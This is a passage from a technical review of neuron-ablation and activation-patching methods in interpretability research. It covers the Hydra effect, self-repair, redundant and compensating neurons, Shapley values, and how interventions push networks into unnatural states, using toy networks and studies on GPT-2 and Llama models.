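Zhou and colleagues controlled for this problem with a baseline. They rotated the layer's activations so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of all the units, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated back. The worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy than when they removed a single unit. The baseline also takes the worst of 365 classes, so chance can't explain the difference. Removing a unit and removing a random mixture had nearly the same effect on overall accuracy.

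These results also fit with the low correlations that Morcos and colleagues reported. Clamping a selective unit did little damage to overall accuracy, but it did more damage to the class it hurt most than clamping other units did. A simple classifier used the strength of each unit's association with each class to predict which of the 365 classes would suffer most. It was right for about 38% of units, while random guessing would almost always be wrong.

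The effects grew when the researchers removed several units that mattered to the same class. Removing the five most important ones lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

Dropout weakened this specialisation. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with 50% dropout in the last convolutional layer, clamping any single unit there did less damage to its worst-hit class. Clamping units in the layer before it did more damage than it had without dropout, so some of the specialisation had moved there.

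### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some single neurons in language models have a clear effect that barely shows up in accuracy. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied six neurons in the final layer of GPT-2 Small. Their outgoing weights are large but point in directions of the residual stream that hardly affect any token's logit.

The researchers clamped each neuron to its mean and measured the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the divisor in the final normalisation frozen at its usual value. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for the six chosen neurons it removed much of clamping's effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it.

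The neurons therefore work mainly through normalisation. When one becomes more active, the divisor grows and all the logits shrink. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 98%. Halving both logits lowers this to 88%. The model's first choice stays the same, but its probabilities are more spread out, so their entropy is higher.

One of the six, neuron 2378, has a particularly strong effect on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each twice in a row. On the second pass, the model can copy from the first, and its predictions become very confident. Capping the neuron at its average value from the first pass, a soft intervention, reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. Capping two of the other neurons raised the entropy slightly.

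On ordinary text, this neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. For instance, GPT-2 Small wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons with the same mechanism in several other models, the largest being LLaMA2 7B.

### Neurons for one language

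Experiments on languages usually clamp large sets of neurons, so they give only indirect evidence about individual ones. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) identified neurons in Llama-3-8B associated with Hindi in its native script but not with Hindi in Latin letters. Clamping them to their mean values on another language multiplied the model's perplexity on Hindi by 7.74. Clamping neurons associated with both scripts had only modest effects. Many supposed "Hindi neurons" may therefore respond more to the writing system than to the language.

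*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) also reports that switching off the neurons associated with a language mainly raises perplexity in that language. But in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), clamping such neurons to zero raised perplexity significantly without a matching fall in task performance. The researchers suggest that clamping these neurons to zero may not really switch them off.

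Switching off larger sets of neurons can do more general damage. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes doing this with two different sets of 1,000 neurons. Without the first set, LLaMA3-8B produced gibberish in every language tested. The researchers believe the second set moves the model's internal state towards the language of its answer. Without that set, models sometimes answered coherently but in the wrong language, such as English for an Italian question or Chinese for a Japanese one.

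The chosen neurons don't always have such large effects. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), switching off grammar-associated units in the attention and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more consistent specialisation in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Under zero, mean and counterfactual ablation, neurons chosen for one type of task always mattered more to that task than neurons chosen for other tasks did.

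### Six neurons and the word "an"

The most precise recent evidence concerns a small group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched ten million prompts for neurons that were often important together. They scored each neuron with a first-order estimate of how much clamping it to zero would change the prediction's log probability, then clamped the resulting groups to test them.

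One group consists of six neurons in six different layers. After the word "an", these neurons promote words that begin with a vowel. The researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and clamped neurons at that last word to zero:

| Neurons clamped to zero | Median KL divergence from the normal prediction | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
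| Everything in the six layers except four neurons that are nearly always important | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Everything in the six layers except those four and the six | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top word's probability averaged 0.57 before the clamp, so a change of 0.42 is large. Clamping six random neurons instead left most predictions nearly unchanged. On one prompt, "Diagnostic services play an", removing the group changed the model's first choice from "essential" to "crucial".

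In the last row, ten of the 86,016 hidden neurons in these layers were enough to keep the prediction almost intact. The first two rows show that removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything, which suggests that some of the damage comes from the neurons still running and not only from the missing six.

Removing any one of the six did almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues describe the group as a kind of redundant voting, where each neuron adds a little support for the same outcome. Simple addition can produce this pattern. Suppose each of six neurons adds 1 to the logit of a vowel word, and the only alternative has a fixed logit of 1.5. The vowel word's probability is then 98.9% with all six neurons, 97.1% with five, 82% with three and 18% with none. Removing the first neuron lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, although all six contribute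 equally to the logit.

Groups of at most 128 neurons explain only part of what the model does. They accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The vowel rule may therefore be an unusually simple case.

### When a few units bring down the whole model

Some studies report that a tiny set of units can disable a language model, but they often use "neuron" more broadly. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) count every row or column of the weight matrices as a neuron, including those in the attention blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found 90 units, or 0.0072% of the total, that stayed highly active across four kinds of prompt.

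Clamping these 90 units to zero made the model score exactly 0 on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, multilingual reasoning and programming. Clamping 90 random units barely changed the scores. The researchers had to clamp about 144,000 random units to bring all four scores to 0.

However, a score of 0 overstates what the model has lost. The knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 0 has probably stopped giving usable answers, though it may still retain some of the knowledge being tested. Results from another model, Qwen3-8B, support this reading, because its scores also fell to 0 while its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. Clamping random units raised it to 17.2.

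Random units are also a weak baseline, since most of them do little on any given input, so Ji and colleagues tried removing units with large weights too. In Llama, removing an equal number of these lowered the mathematics score from 49.6% to 29.5% on average. This loss was far larger than the one-point loss from removing random units, but well short of a collapse.

Clamping the 90 units to their mean values, calculated from the model's response to a single prompt, also reduced every score to 0. So these units don't seem to act as constants, unlike the very large activations that Sun and colleagues could replace with their means.

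Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found even smaller sets. They added strong random noise to a model's input, ranked units by how much their values changed, and clamped the highest-ranked ones to zero until the model failed. Most of the critical units were outputs of MLP blocks, which feed directly into the residual stream, and not the hidden neurons inside those blocks. In two small Llama models, four units were enough. The researchers also tested every combination of the four:

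| Units clamped to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1.6 million | 387,000 |

Anyone testing these units one at a time would have dismissed all four. Qin and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of a tightly connected circuit. But the units may instead produce the very large activations described earlier, and the model may still work as long as one of them remains. Qin and colleagues tried to rule out such outliers by repeating the experiment at higher numerical precision, and they got the same results. That test rules out rounding errors but not units with very large values. Clamping the four units to their means would be more informative.

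Hidden neurons inside the MLP blocks were less critical. Qin and colleagues also zeroed the values from which these blocks compute their hidden activations. Zeroing them for the ten highest-ranked units raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama and from 13.5 to 16.5 in the 3-billion-parameter one. With 1,000 units, it rose to 307 and 498. This is serious damage, but the perplexities stayed far below the hundreds of thousands.

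### How much does one neuron matter?

The evidence indicates that removing a typical hidden neuron has little effect on average performance, but it is much weaker evidence that the neuron has no role. The bed unit has a large effect on two of 365 classes, neuron 2378 changes the model's confidence more than its answers, and each of the six neurons for "an" contributes to a prediction that the model still makes without it. An experiment that removed one neuron and measured only overall accuracy could have missed all three effects.

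Removing a neuron is also a different test from forcing it to an extreme value, as Davies did with the dog neuron. An extreme clamp shows how much a neuron can influence later layers, but not how much it does so at its normal values.

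## Why can clamping a neuron change nothing although the network uses it?

On the input (1, 1), the unaltered Network B relies on h2 to cancel h1, yet clamping h2 to 0 leaves the output at 0. These are the possible clamps on that input:

| Clamp | h1 | h2 | p | g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| g to 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 and g to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

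With h2 clamped to 0, p rises to 2, but g, which is normally 0, rises to 1 and cancels it. Clamping g alone to 0 changes nothing because g is already 0. The network gives a wrong answer only when both neurons are clamped. On the other three binary inputs, h2 and g are already 0, so none of these clamps has an effect. An experimenter who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that Network B needs neither of them.

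### Total and direct effects

McGrath and colleagues distinguish two ways to measure a clamp's effect. If y is the normal output on an input, then:

total effect = (output under do(h = c)) − y

direct effect = (output under do(h = c), with every other hidden neuron held at its normal value) − y

The total effect lets everything downstream respond to the clamp, while the direct effect counts only h's own connection to the output.

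The total effect of do(h2 = 0) on (1, 1) is 0. By the strict definition the direct effect is also 0, but only because h2 acts on the output entirely through p and g. It is more informative to treat the route through p as direct and hold only g at its normal value. The output is then 2, so the effect through p is 2. Holding p at 0 and letting g respond gives an output of −2, so the effect through g is −2. The two effects add up to the total of 0.

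*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say the boulder caused the survival, since the hiker would have survived without it too. Similarly, clamping h2 changes g, and the value of g then affects the output, but clamping h2 doesn't change the output. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks, because there are usually many paths between two neurons. A researcher who has confirmed each link in a chain therefore still has to test whether the last neuron depends on the first.

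### What a null result can mean

When clamping a neuron changes nothing, there are three possible explanations:

- The neuron is unused, so the output doesn't depend on it.
- It is redundant, because another neuron that is already active supplies enough of the same signal.
- A downstream neuron compensates by changing its own value and offsetting the loss.

In Network B, g compensates for h2. Neurons can also be redundant. Suppose two neurons a and b are both 1 and the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). The output stays at 1 if either neuron is clamped to 0, and falls to 0 only if both are.

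A second clamp can tell these cases apart. After clamping h, the experimenter either holds another neuron at its normal value or clamps that neuron to 0 as well:

| Explanation | Other neuron held at its normal value | Other neuron also clamped to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| h is unused | No change | Same result as clamping the other neuron alone |
| The other neuron makes h redundant | No change | Output changes |
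| The other neuron compensates for h | Output changes | Output changes |

In Network B, the two columns describe the same experiment because g is normally 0. In a large network, it is hard to show that a neuron is unused because there are always more neurons and combinations to try.

Patching in the opposite direction is a check that takes less computation. Patching h2's value from (0, 1) into a run on (1, 1) sets h2 to 0 and doesn't change the output. Patching its value from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) sets h2 to 1, and the output falls from 1 to 0. In this second case g stays inactive, so it can't mask the effect of h2.

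The two directions can also disagree in language models. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested this in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. They paired each prompt with an altered one in which no name was repeated. Patching one attention head's normal output into runs on the altered prompts raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Patching the head's altered output into normal runs lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it 12th. The results differ because the head's effect depends on what the other components are doing. Researchers usually rank components by patching altered values into a normal run, which can badly understate the importance of a head like this one.

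### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a language model and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They used a 7-billion-parameter model with the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They applied resample ablation to one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing the layer's output A at the last token with its value a(x′) from another prompt x′. They write this as do(A = a(x′)). Single replacements gave noisy results, so they used 15 for each prompt.

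The total effect was the change in the logit of the model's original top-ranked token. The researchers measured the direct effect, which is one layer's own contribution, without a second run. They converted that layer's output alone into logits, with the normalisation divisor frozen.

They expected ablation to do at least as much damage as losing this contribution, because ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it did less damage. To find out why, they recalculated the later layers' contributions after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many MLP layers normally lower the top token's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

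In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The larger the ablated layer's direct effect, the more the later layers compensated. At layer 23 of 32, this relationship explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers. Compensation was usually incomplete, so ablation still partly indicates which layers matter. But a small total effect is weak evidence that a layer is unimportant.

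Earlier researchers had attributed this behaviour to dropout, but the model in this study was trained without it, so dropout can't be the only cause.

### Single heads and the role of normalisation

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested a less drastic intervention on a broader range of text. They ablated individual attention heads in several models instead of a whole layer, and used ordinary training text instead of prompts about facts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

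Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clear explanation was unlikely.

Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation, because removing a head's output usually shrinks the divisor. If nothing else downstream changes, then:

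change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has responded to the ablation.

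Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. The type of ablation also affects how often the divisor shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

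Two later studies found a smaller role for normalisation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied heads in GPT-2 Small that become more important after other heads are removed. These backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance when the normalisation was frozen. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in four larger models. The studies measured different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but normalisation can't account for all of the compensation.

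Some of the rest comes from individual neurons that normally oppose a head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 times whatever the head adds, removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found many neurons of this type in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the single neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of a particular head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons involved varied with the text, so a researcher can't list them once and clamp them in every later experiment.

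### A mechanism or a by-product?

McGrath and colleagues point out that the Hydra effect looks like a waste of parameters, because it protects a model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use. They conjecture that training updates may occasionally break parts of a network, and that a network able to cope with this would train better. If so, compensation would be a real mechanism, but its purpose would be to help training.

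Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. A later head does a task only if an earlier head hasn't already done it, so it can take over when the earlier head is missing. Some evidence supports this. On the task with two names, certain heads normally copy the right name to the output, and researchers had labelled others as backups because they did so only after an ablation. On more general text, the backups sometimes copy names without an ablation. They also start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the earlier heads normally read. However, some kinds of head don't seem to have a backup, so the hypothesis can't describe everything the models do.

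Compensation may also be a by-product of the ablation. The divisor shrinks after an ablation because of arithmetic, and Li and Janson warn that spoofing can make later activations behave in ways that training did not regulate. In Network B the compensation is entirely a by-product, because no input activates g. A silent unit like g can also cause the opposite error, in which a clamp has an effect through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

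Ahmad and colleagues propose an explanation between these two. They argue that compensating components are already active in the normal model, where they oppose the component that the researcher later removes. Ablation then weakens this opposition rather than switching anything on.

They tested this by asking four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers clamped these neurons to a series of values and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other components supported the correct verdict. They fitted a straight line for each component:

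contribution = own + γλ

λ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal values, −1 when they have their values from the opposite version of the statement, and 0 halfway between. A component that switched on only after a loss would stay flat at first and then rise. g behaves this way on (1, 1), because it becomes active only once h2 falls below 0.5. In the language models, the contributions mostly followed straight lines. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

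The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components and negative for 52 of them. A component with a negative slope contributes more to the correct verdict as the core neurons' signal gets weaker. For example, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it normally lowered the correct verdict's score by 2.1. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal, the neuron's contribution rose to +3.9.

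This is good evidence that at least some compensation comes from opposition that was already there. But the main experiment covered one task, and the researchers had chosen components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Other backup heads don't all fit this explanation. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small, one backup head went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24, which fits the idea of released opposition. Another head's effect rose from almost nothing (0.05) to 0.31, which looks more like a backup switching on. Three others had about the same effect before and after, so they aren't really backups for the ablated heads.

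A researcher can therefore check whether a compensating component ever does the same job on unaltered inputs. The backup heads that copy names in ordinary text do, but g does not. Components in the same model can differ in this respect.

### Clamping components together

Clamping h2 and g together reveals an effect that neither clamp shows alone. The interaction between two neurons measures this difference:

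interaction = (effect of both clamps) − (effect of the first) − (effect of the second)

The interaction between h2 and g on the input (1, 1) is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. Three neurons have three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction, and the number of terms doubles with each additional neuron.

Interactions between components can be large in language models. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To confirm that the backups were compensating, they removed the main heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

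Removing more components doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as the circuit for this task, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing, so their contribution has no fixed size or sign.

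Researchers can't test every combination, because a model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10^43 subsets. There are even more relations between groups. Bleher estimates around 3^N for N neurons, because each neuron can belong to the first group, the second group or neither.

The search takes far fewer runs if the researcher already knows which components to remove first. Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much their effects grow when the main heads are missing. For the 141 remaining heads, this takes 284 runs per prompt, including two baseline runs. When they compared a known backup with another head, this method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model.

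Gong and colleagues prove that a silent backup and an irrelevant component can have identical scores in the intact model. For example, we can add to Network B a neuron n = ReLU(−h1 − 1) with the same outgoing weight as g. Both neurons output 0 on every input, so clamping either one to 0 has no effect, and the output is equally sensitive to a small change in either. But clamping h2 to 0 makes g active on (1, 1), while n stays silent.

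### Averaging over every subset

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a reward among players, takes every combination into account without needing a known starting set. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply it to networks. They start with all the neurons ablated and restore them one by one in a random order. A neuron's score is the average improvement when its turn comes:

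φ_i = average over all orders of [V(S plus neuron i) − V(S)]

S is the set of neurons restored before neuron i, and V is the network's performance with only those neurons working.

Suppose we compute Shapley values for only h2 and g in Network B, ablating a neuron by clamping it to 0. With both neurons ablated, the network gets three of the four inputs right. Restoring either neuron raises accuracy from 75% to 100%, and restoring the other then adds nothing. Each neuron is restored first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 12.5 percentage points. These values reflect an effect that single clamps miss, but they give h2 and g equal credit, although the unaltered network uses h2 and never g.

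An exact score for one of n neurons requires a comparison for each of the 2^(n−1) subsets of the other neurons. Ghorbani and Zou studied the image classifier Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, so the number of subsets has more than 5,000 digits. They instead sampled random orderings of the filters and used two shortcuts. They skipped subsets missing so many filters that the network no longer worked, and they stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each shortcut made the calculation roughly ten times faster. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) also uses the second shortcut.

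Ablating the ten filters with the highest Shapley scores reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top twenty reduced it to 8%. Ablating twenty random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter to a single class, such as zebras. Ablating the filters with the highest Shapley scores for that class lowered accuracy on it more than ablating the filters that ranked highest when clamped one at a time.

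These results show that the scores identify filters the network can't easily do without. The scores are less informative about how the intact network works, because more than half of the other neurons are missing in about half of the comparisons behind a neuron's exact score. This happens because the neuron is equally likely to come at any point in a random order.

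## When does clamping create a state no input could produce, and when does that mislead?

A clamp can take a network outside its natural states in two ways. The clamped value may be one that the neuron never outputs, or it may be an ordinary value that clashes with the values of other neurons. Both are possible in Network A on the input (1, 1):

| Clamp | h1 | h2 | Does h2 ever take this value? | Does this pair ever occur? | Output |
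|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| h2 to −3 | 2 | −3 | no | no | 8 |
| h2 to 0 | 2 | 0 | yes | no | 2 |

An experimenter can detect that −3 is out of range by recording the values that h2 takes. The clamp to 0 passes that check, because h2 is 0 on three of the four binary inputs. On the fourth, h1 is 2 and h2 is normally 1, so clamping h2 to 0 creates a pair of values that no input produces, and the network outputs 2, which it never does unaltered. Detecting the impossible pair requires recording both neurons together, since each value occurs separately on some input.

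Setting h2 to −3 takes it outside its marginal distribution, the distribution of h2 on its own, because no input gives h2 that value. Setting h2 to 0 on (1, 1) departs only from the joint distribution of the hidden neurons, because some inputs do give h2 the value 0, but never together with the values the other neurons have on (1, 1).

Some clamps neither create an unnatural state nor mislead. When h2 is 0, h1 can be anything from 0 to 1, so on the input (0, 1), clamping h1 to 0.5 or to 0 gives a natural pair, (0.5, 0) or (0, 0). The second clamp is an exception to Bleher's claim that setting activations directly to zero takes a network off its natural states. Whether a clamp does so depends on which values the neuron can naturally take given the other neurons' activations. Because h1 always determines h2, any clamp that changes h2 alone creates an unnatural state.

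### Why swapping natural values isn't safe

Patching avoids marginal departures, because the inserted value is one that the neuron takes on another input, but it can still cause joint departures. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a simple case. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 (about 1.41) from the centre. For a disc of any radius, a swap can produce a state √2 times the radius from the centre.

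The proof shows only that some swaps leave the disc. If the experimenter picks both states uniformly at random from the disc, about 9.5% of swaps land outside it.

Grant and colleagues also work out which sets of natural states are safe, meaning that patching a neuron's value from one natural state into another always gives a natural state. Such a set must contain every combination of the neurons' individual values. We can build any combination by starting from a natural state with the desired first value, patching in the second neuron from a natural state with the desired second value, and continuing through the rest. Every step gives a natural state. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with its sides parallel to the neurons' axes.

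In such a box, the value of one neuron doesn't limit the value of another. This is unlikely to hold for neurons in the same layer, because they receive the same inputs. On binary inputs, for example, h1 takes three values and h2 takes two, but only three of the six combinations occur.

### How far do common interventions move a language model?

Grant and colleagues measured the effect of three interventions on the residual stream of language models. None of them clamps a single neuron:

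- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations for two groups of inputs. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in 100 contexts and at four token positions.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces the activations with its own reconstruction of them. They tested 2,000 reconstructions in layer 25 of the same model.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in the space of activations carry a particular piece of information, and patches only those. They tested 1,000 patched states in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Llama family.

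They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that the points in one cloud must travel to match another. For all three interventions, this distance was greater than the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations.

This is good evidence that the altered activations have a different distribution, but it doesn't show that any particular activation is impossible. Grant and colleagues add that the result doesn't invalidate the methods. Researchers had already used them to change the models' behaviour as intended, so the altered states were not simply breaking the models.

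### Changes that later layers ignore

An unnatural state does not distort the output if later layers do not depend on what makes it unnatural. In both example networks, the next layer depends on h1 and h2 only through h1 − 2·h2, which stays the same when 2 is added to h1 and 1 to h2. On the input (0, 1), clamping h1 to 3 and h2 to 1 creates a pair that no input produces, since h1 = 3 would require h2 = 2. But p is still ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, and g is still 0.

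The null space of a weight matrix is the set of changes that the matrix maps to zero. Grant and colleagues extend the idea from one matrix to everything downstream. A change belongs to the behavioural null space if adding it to every state in a specified set leaves the output unchanged in each case.

A change can be harmless even if it doesn't lie in the null space of any matrix. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a value b, and b normally matches another value a, with both equal to 1 or both equal to 5. Patching b from an input where both are 1 into an input where both are 5 gives a = 5 and b = 1. This pair never occurs naturally, but b is still positive, so the output doesn't change. A researcher who wants to know which direction carries b can accept this unnatural state.

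Whether a change is harmless can also depend on what the researcher is claiming. In the example with h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, the total that reaches p is unchanged, but the part from h1 has risen from 1 to 3 and the part from h2 has fallen from 0 to −2. The change doesn't affect a claim about the output, but it would mislead a researcher about how much each neuron normally contributes.

### A correct answer by the wrong route

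The more worrying cases involve hidden pathways, which are silent in natural states but become active under an intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this produces exactly the answer that the experimenter hoped for. Four activations, a1 to a4, feed three ReLU units:

```
u1 = ReLU(0.75·a1 + 0.25·a2 + 0.5·a4 − 0.5)
u2 = ReLU(a2 − 0.5)
u3 = ReLU(a1 + a2 − a3 − a4)
score = u1 + u2 + u3
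```

A positive score means class A, and a score of 0 means class B. Each class has two natural states. The mean of the class-A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the mean of the class-B states is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The experimenter adds this difference to each class-B state to see whether it becomes class A:

| State | a1, a2, a3, a4 | u1 | u2 | u3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
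| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit works in both cases, but in case 1 the entire score comes from u3, which is 0 in all four natural states. The network never uses u3 to recognise class A, so the edit's success is no evidence about how the network normally recognises it.

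In case 2 the score comes from u1, which the network does use for class A. But this success depends on the edited state having a4 = 0.5, whereas both natural class-A states have a4 = 0. The 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total in u1, and without it u1 would be 0.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. Then u3 becomes inactive and the score drops to 0, which they take to confirm that the effect came from leaving the natural states. The nearest mixture is the class-A mean for both edited states, so the check also rejects case 2. The check also has a weakness, because the class-A mean isn't a natural state in this example and the network doesn't assign it to class A.

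### An edit that fails in another context

A hidden pathway can also cause trouble that the original test doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues add a final layer with three outputs and a context value v, which comes from elsewhere in the network:

```
A = u1 + u2 + 0.5·u3
B = 0.25
C = u3 + v − 1
```

The network predicts the class with the highest output, and ties go to the class listed first. In the edited state of case 1, u3 is 0.5 and the other units are 0, so A and B are both 0.25 and C is v − 0.5. The network therefore predicts A, by the tie rule, when v is at most 0.75, and C when v is higher.

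No natural state behaves this way. With u3 at 0, C is v − 1, so it exceeds B's 0.25 only when v is above 1.25. At v = 0.9, for example, the edit turns a class-B state into class C, although the network would not output C for any of the four natural states in that context. An experimenter who tested the edit only at v = 0 would see the expected class A and have no reason to suspect this.

The edited state in case 2 does not carry this risk, because its values of u1, u2 and u3 are identical to those of a natural class-A state. The final layer therefore processes both states identically in every context. The first layer's activations are unnatural in both cases, but the next layer's are unnatural only in case 1.

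Grant and colleagues call these effects dormant behavioural changes. Finding all of them would require testing every context, which is impossible in a large model. They recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from natural states, excluding changes in the null space, and repeating the test in different contexts.

### Pathways that normally cancel out

A hidden pathway can involve units that are active all the time. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, the output is

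y = h1 − h2 + ½·h3 + ½·h4

and every input makes h1 and h2 equal. They always cancel, so h3 and h4 alone decide the output. Suppose one input gives (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Patching only h2 from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1. The answer flips just as it would if h2 carried the decision, but in the unaltered network h2 never affects y.

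Exact cancellation between two neurons is probably rare, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. It becomes more likely when the experimenter can patch along any direction in activation space, because there are many more combinations to choose from.

### The dispute over subspace patching

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter shifts one input's activations along v to match the other's, leaving everything at right angles to v unchanged. Patching a single neuron is the special case where v lies along that neuron's axis. With DAS, the experimenter trains v so that the patch changes the output in the desired way.

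Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this training can find a direction the model doesn't use. They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output:

```
h1 = x
h2 = 0
h3 = x
output = 2·h2 + h3
```

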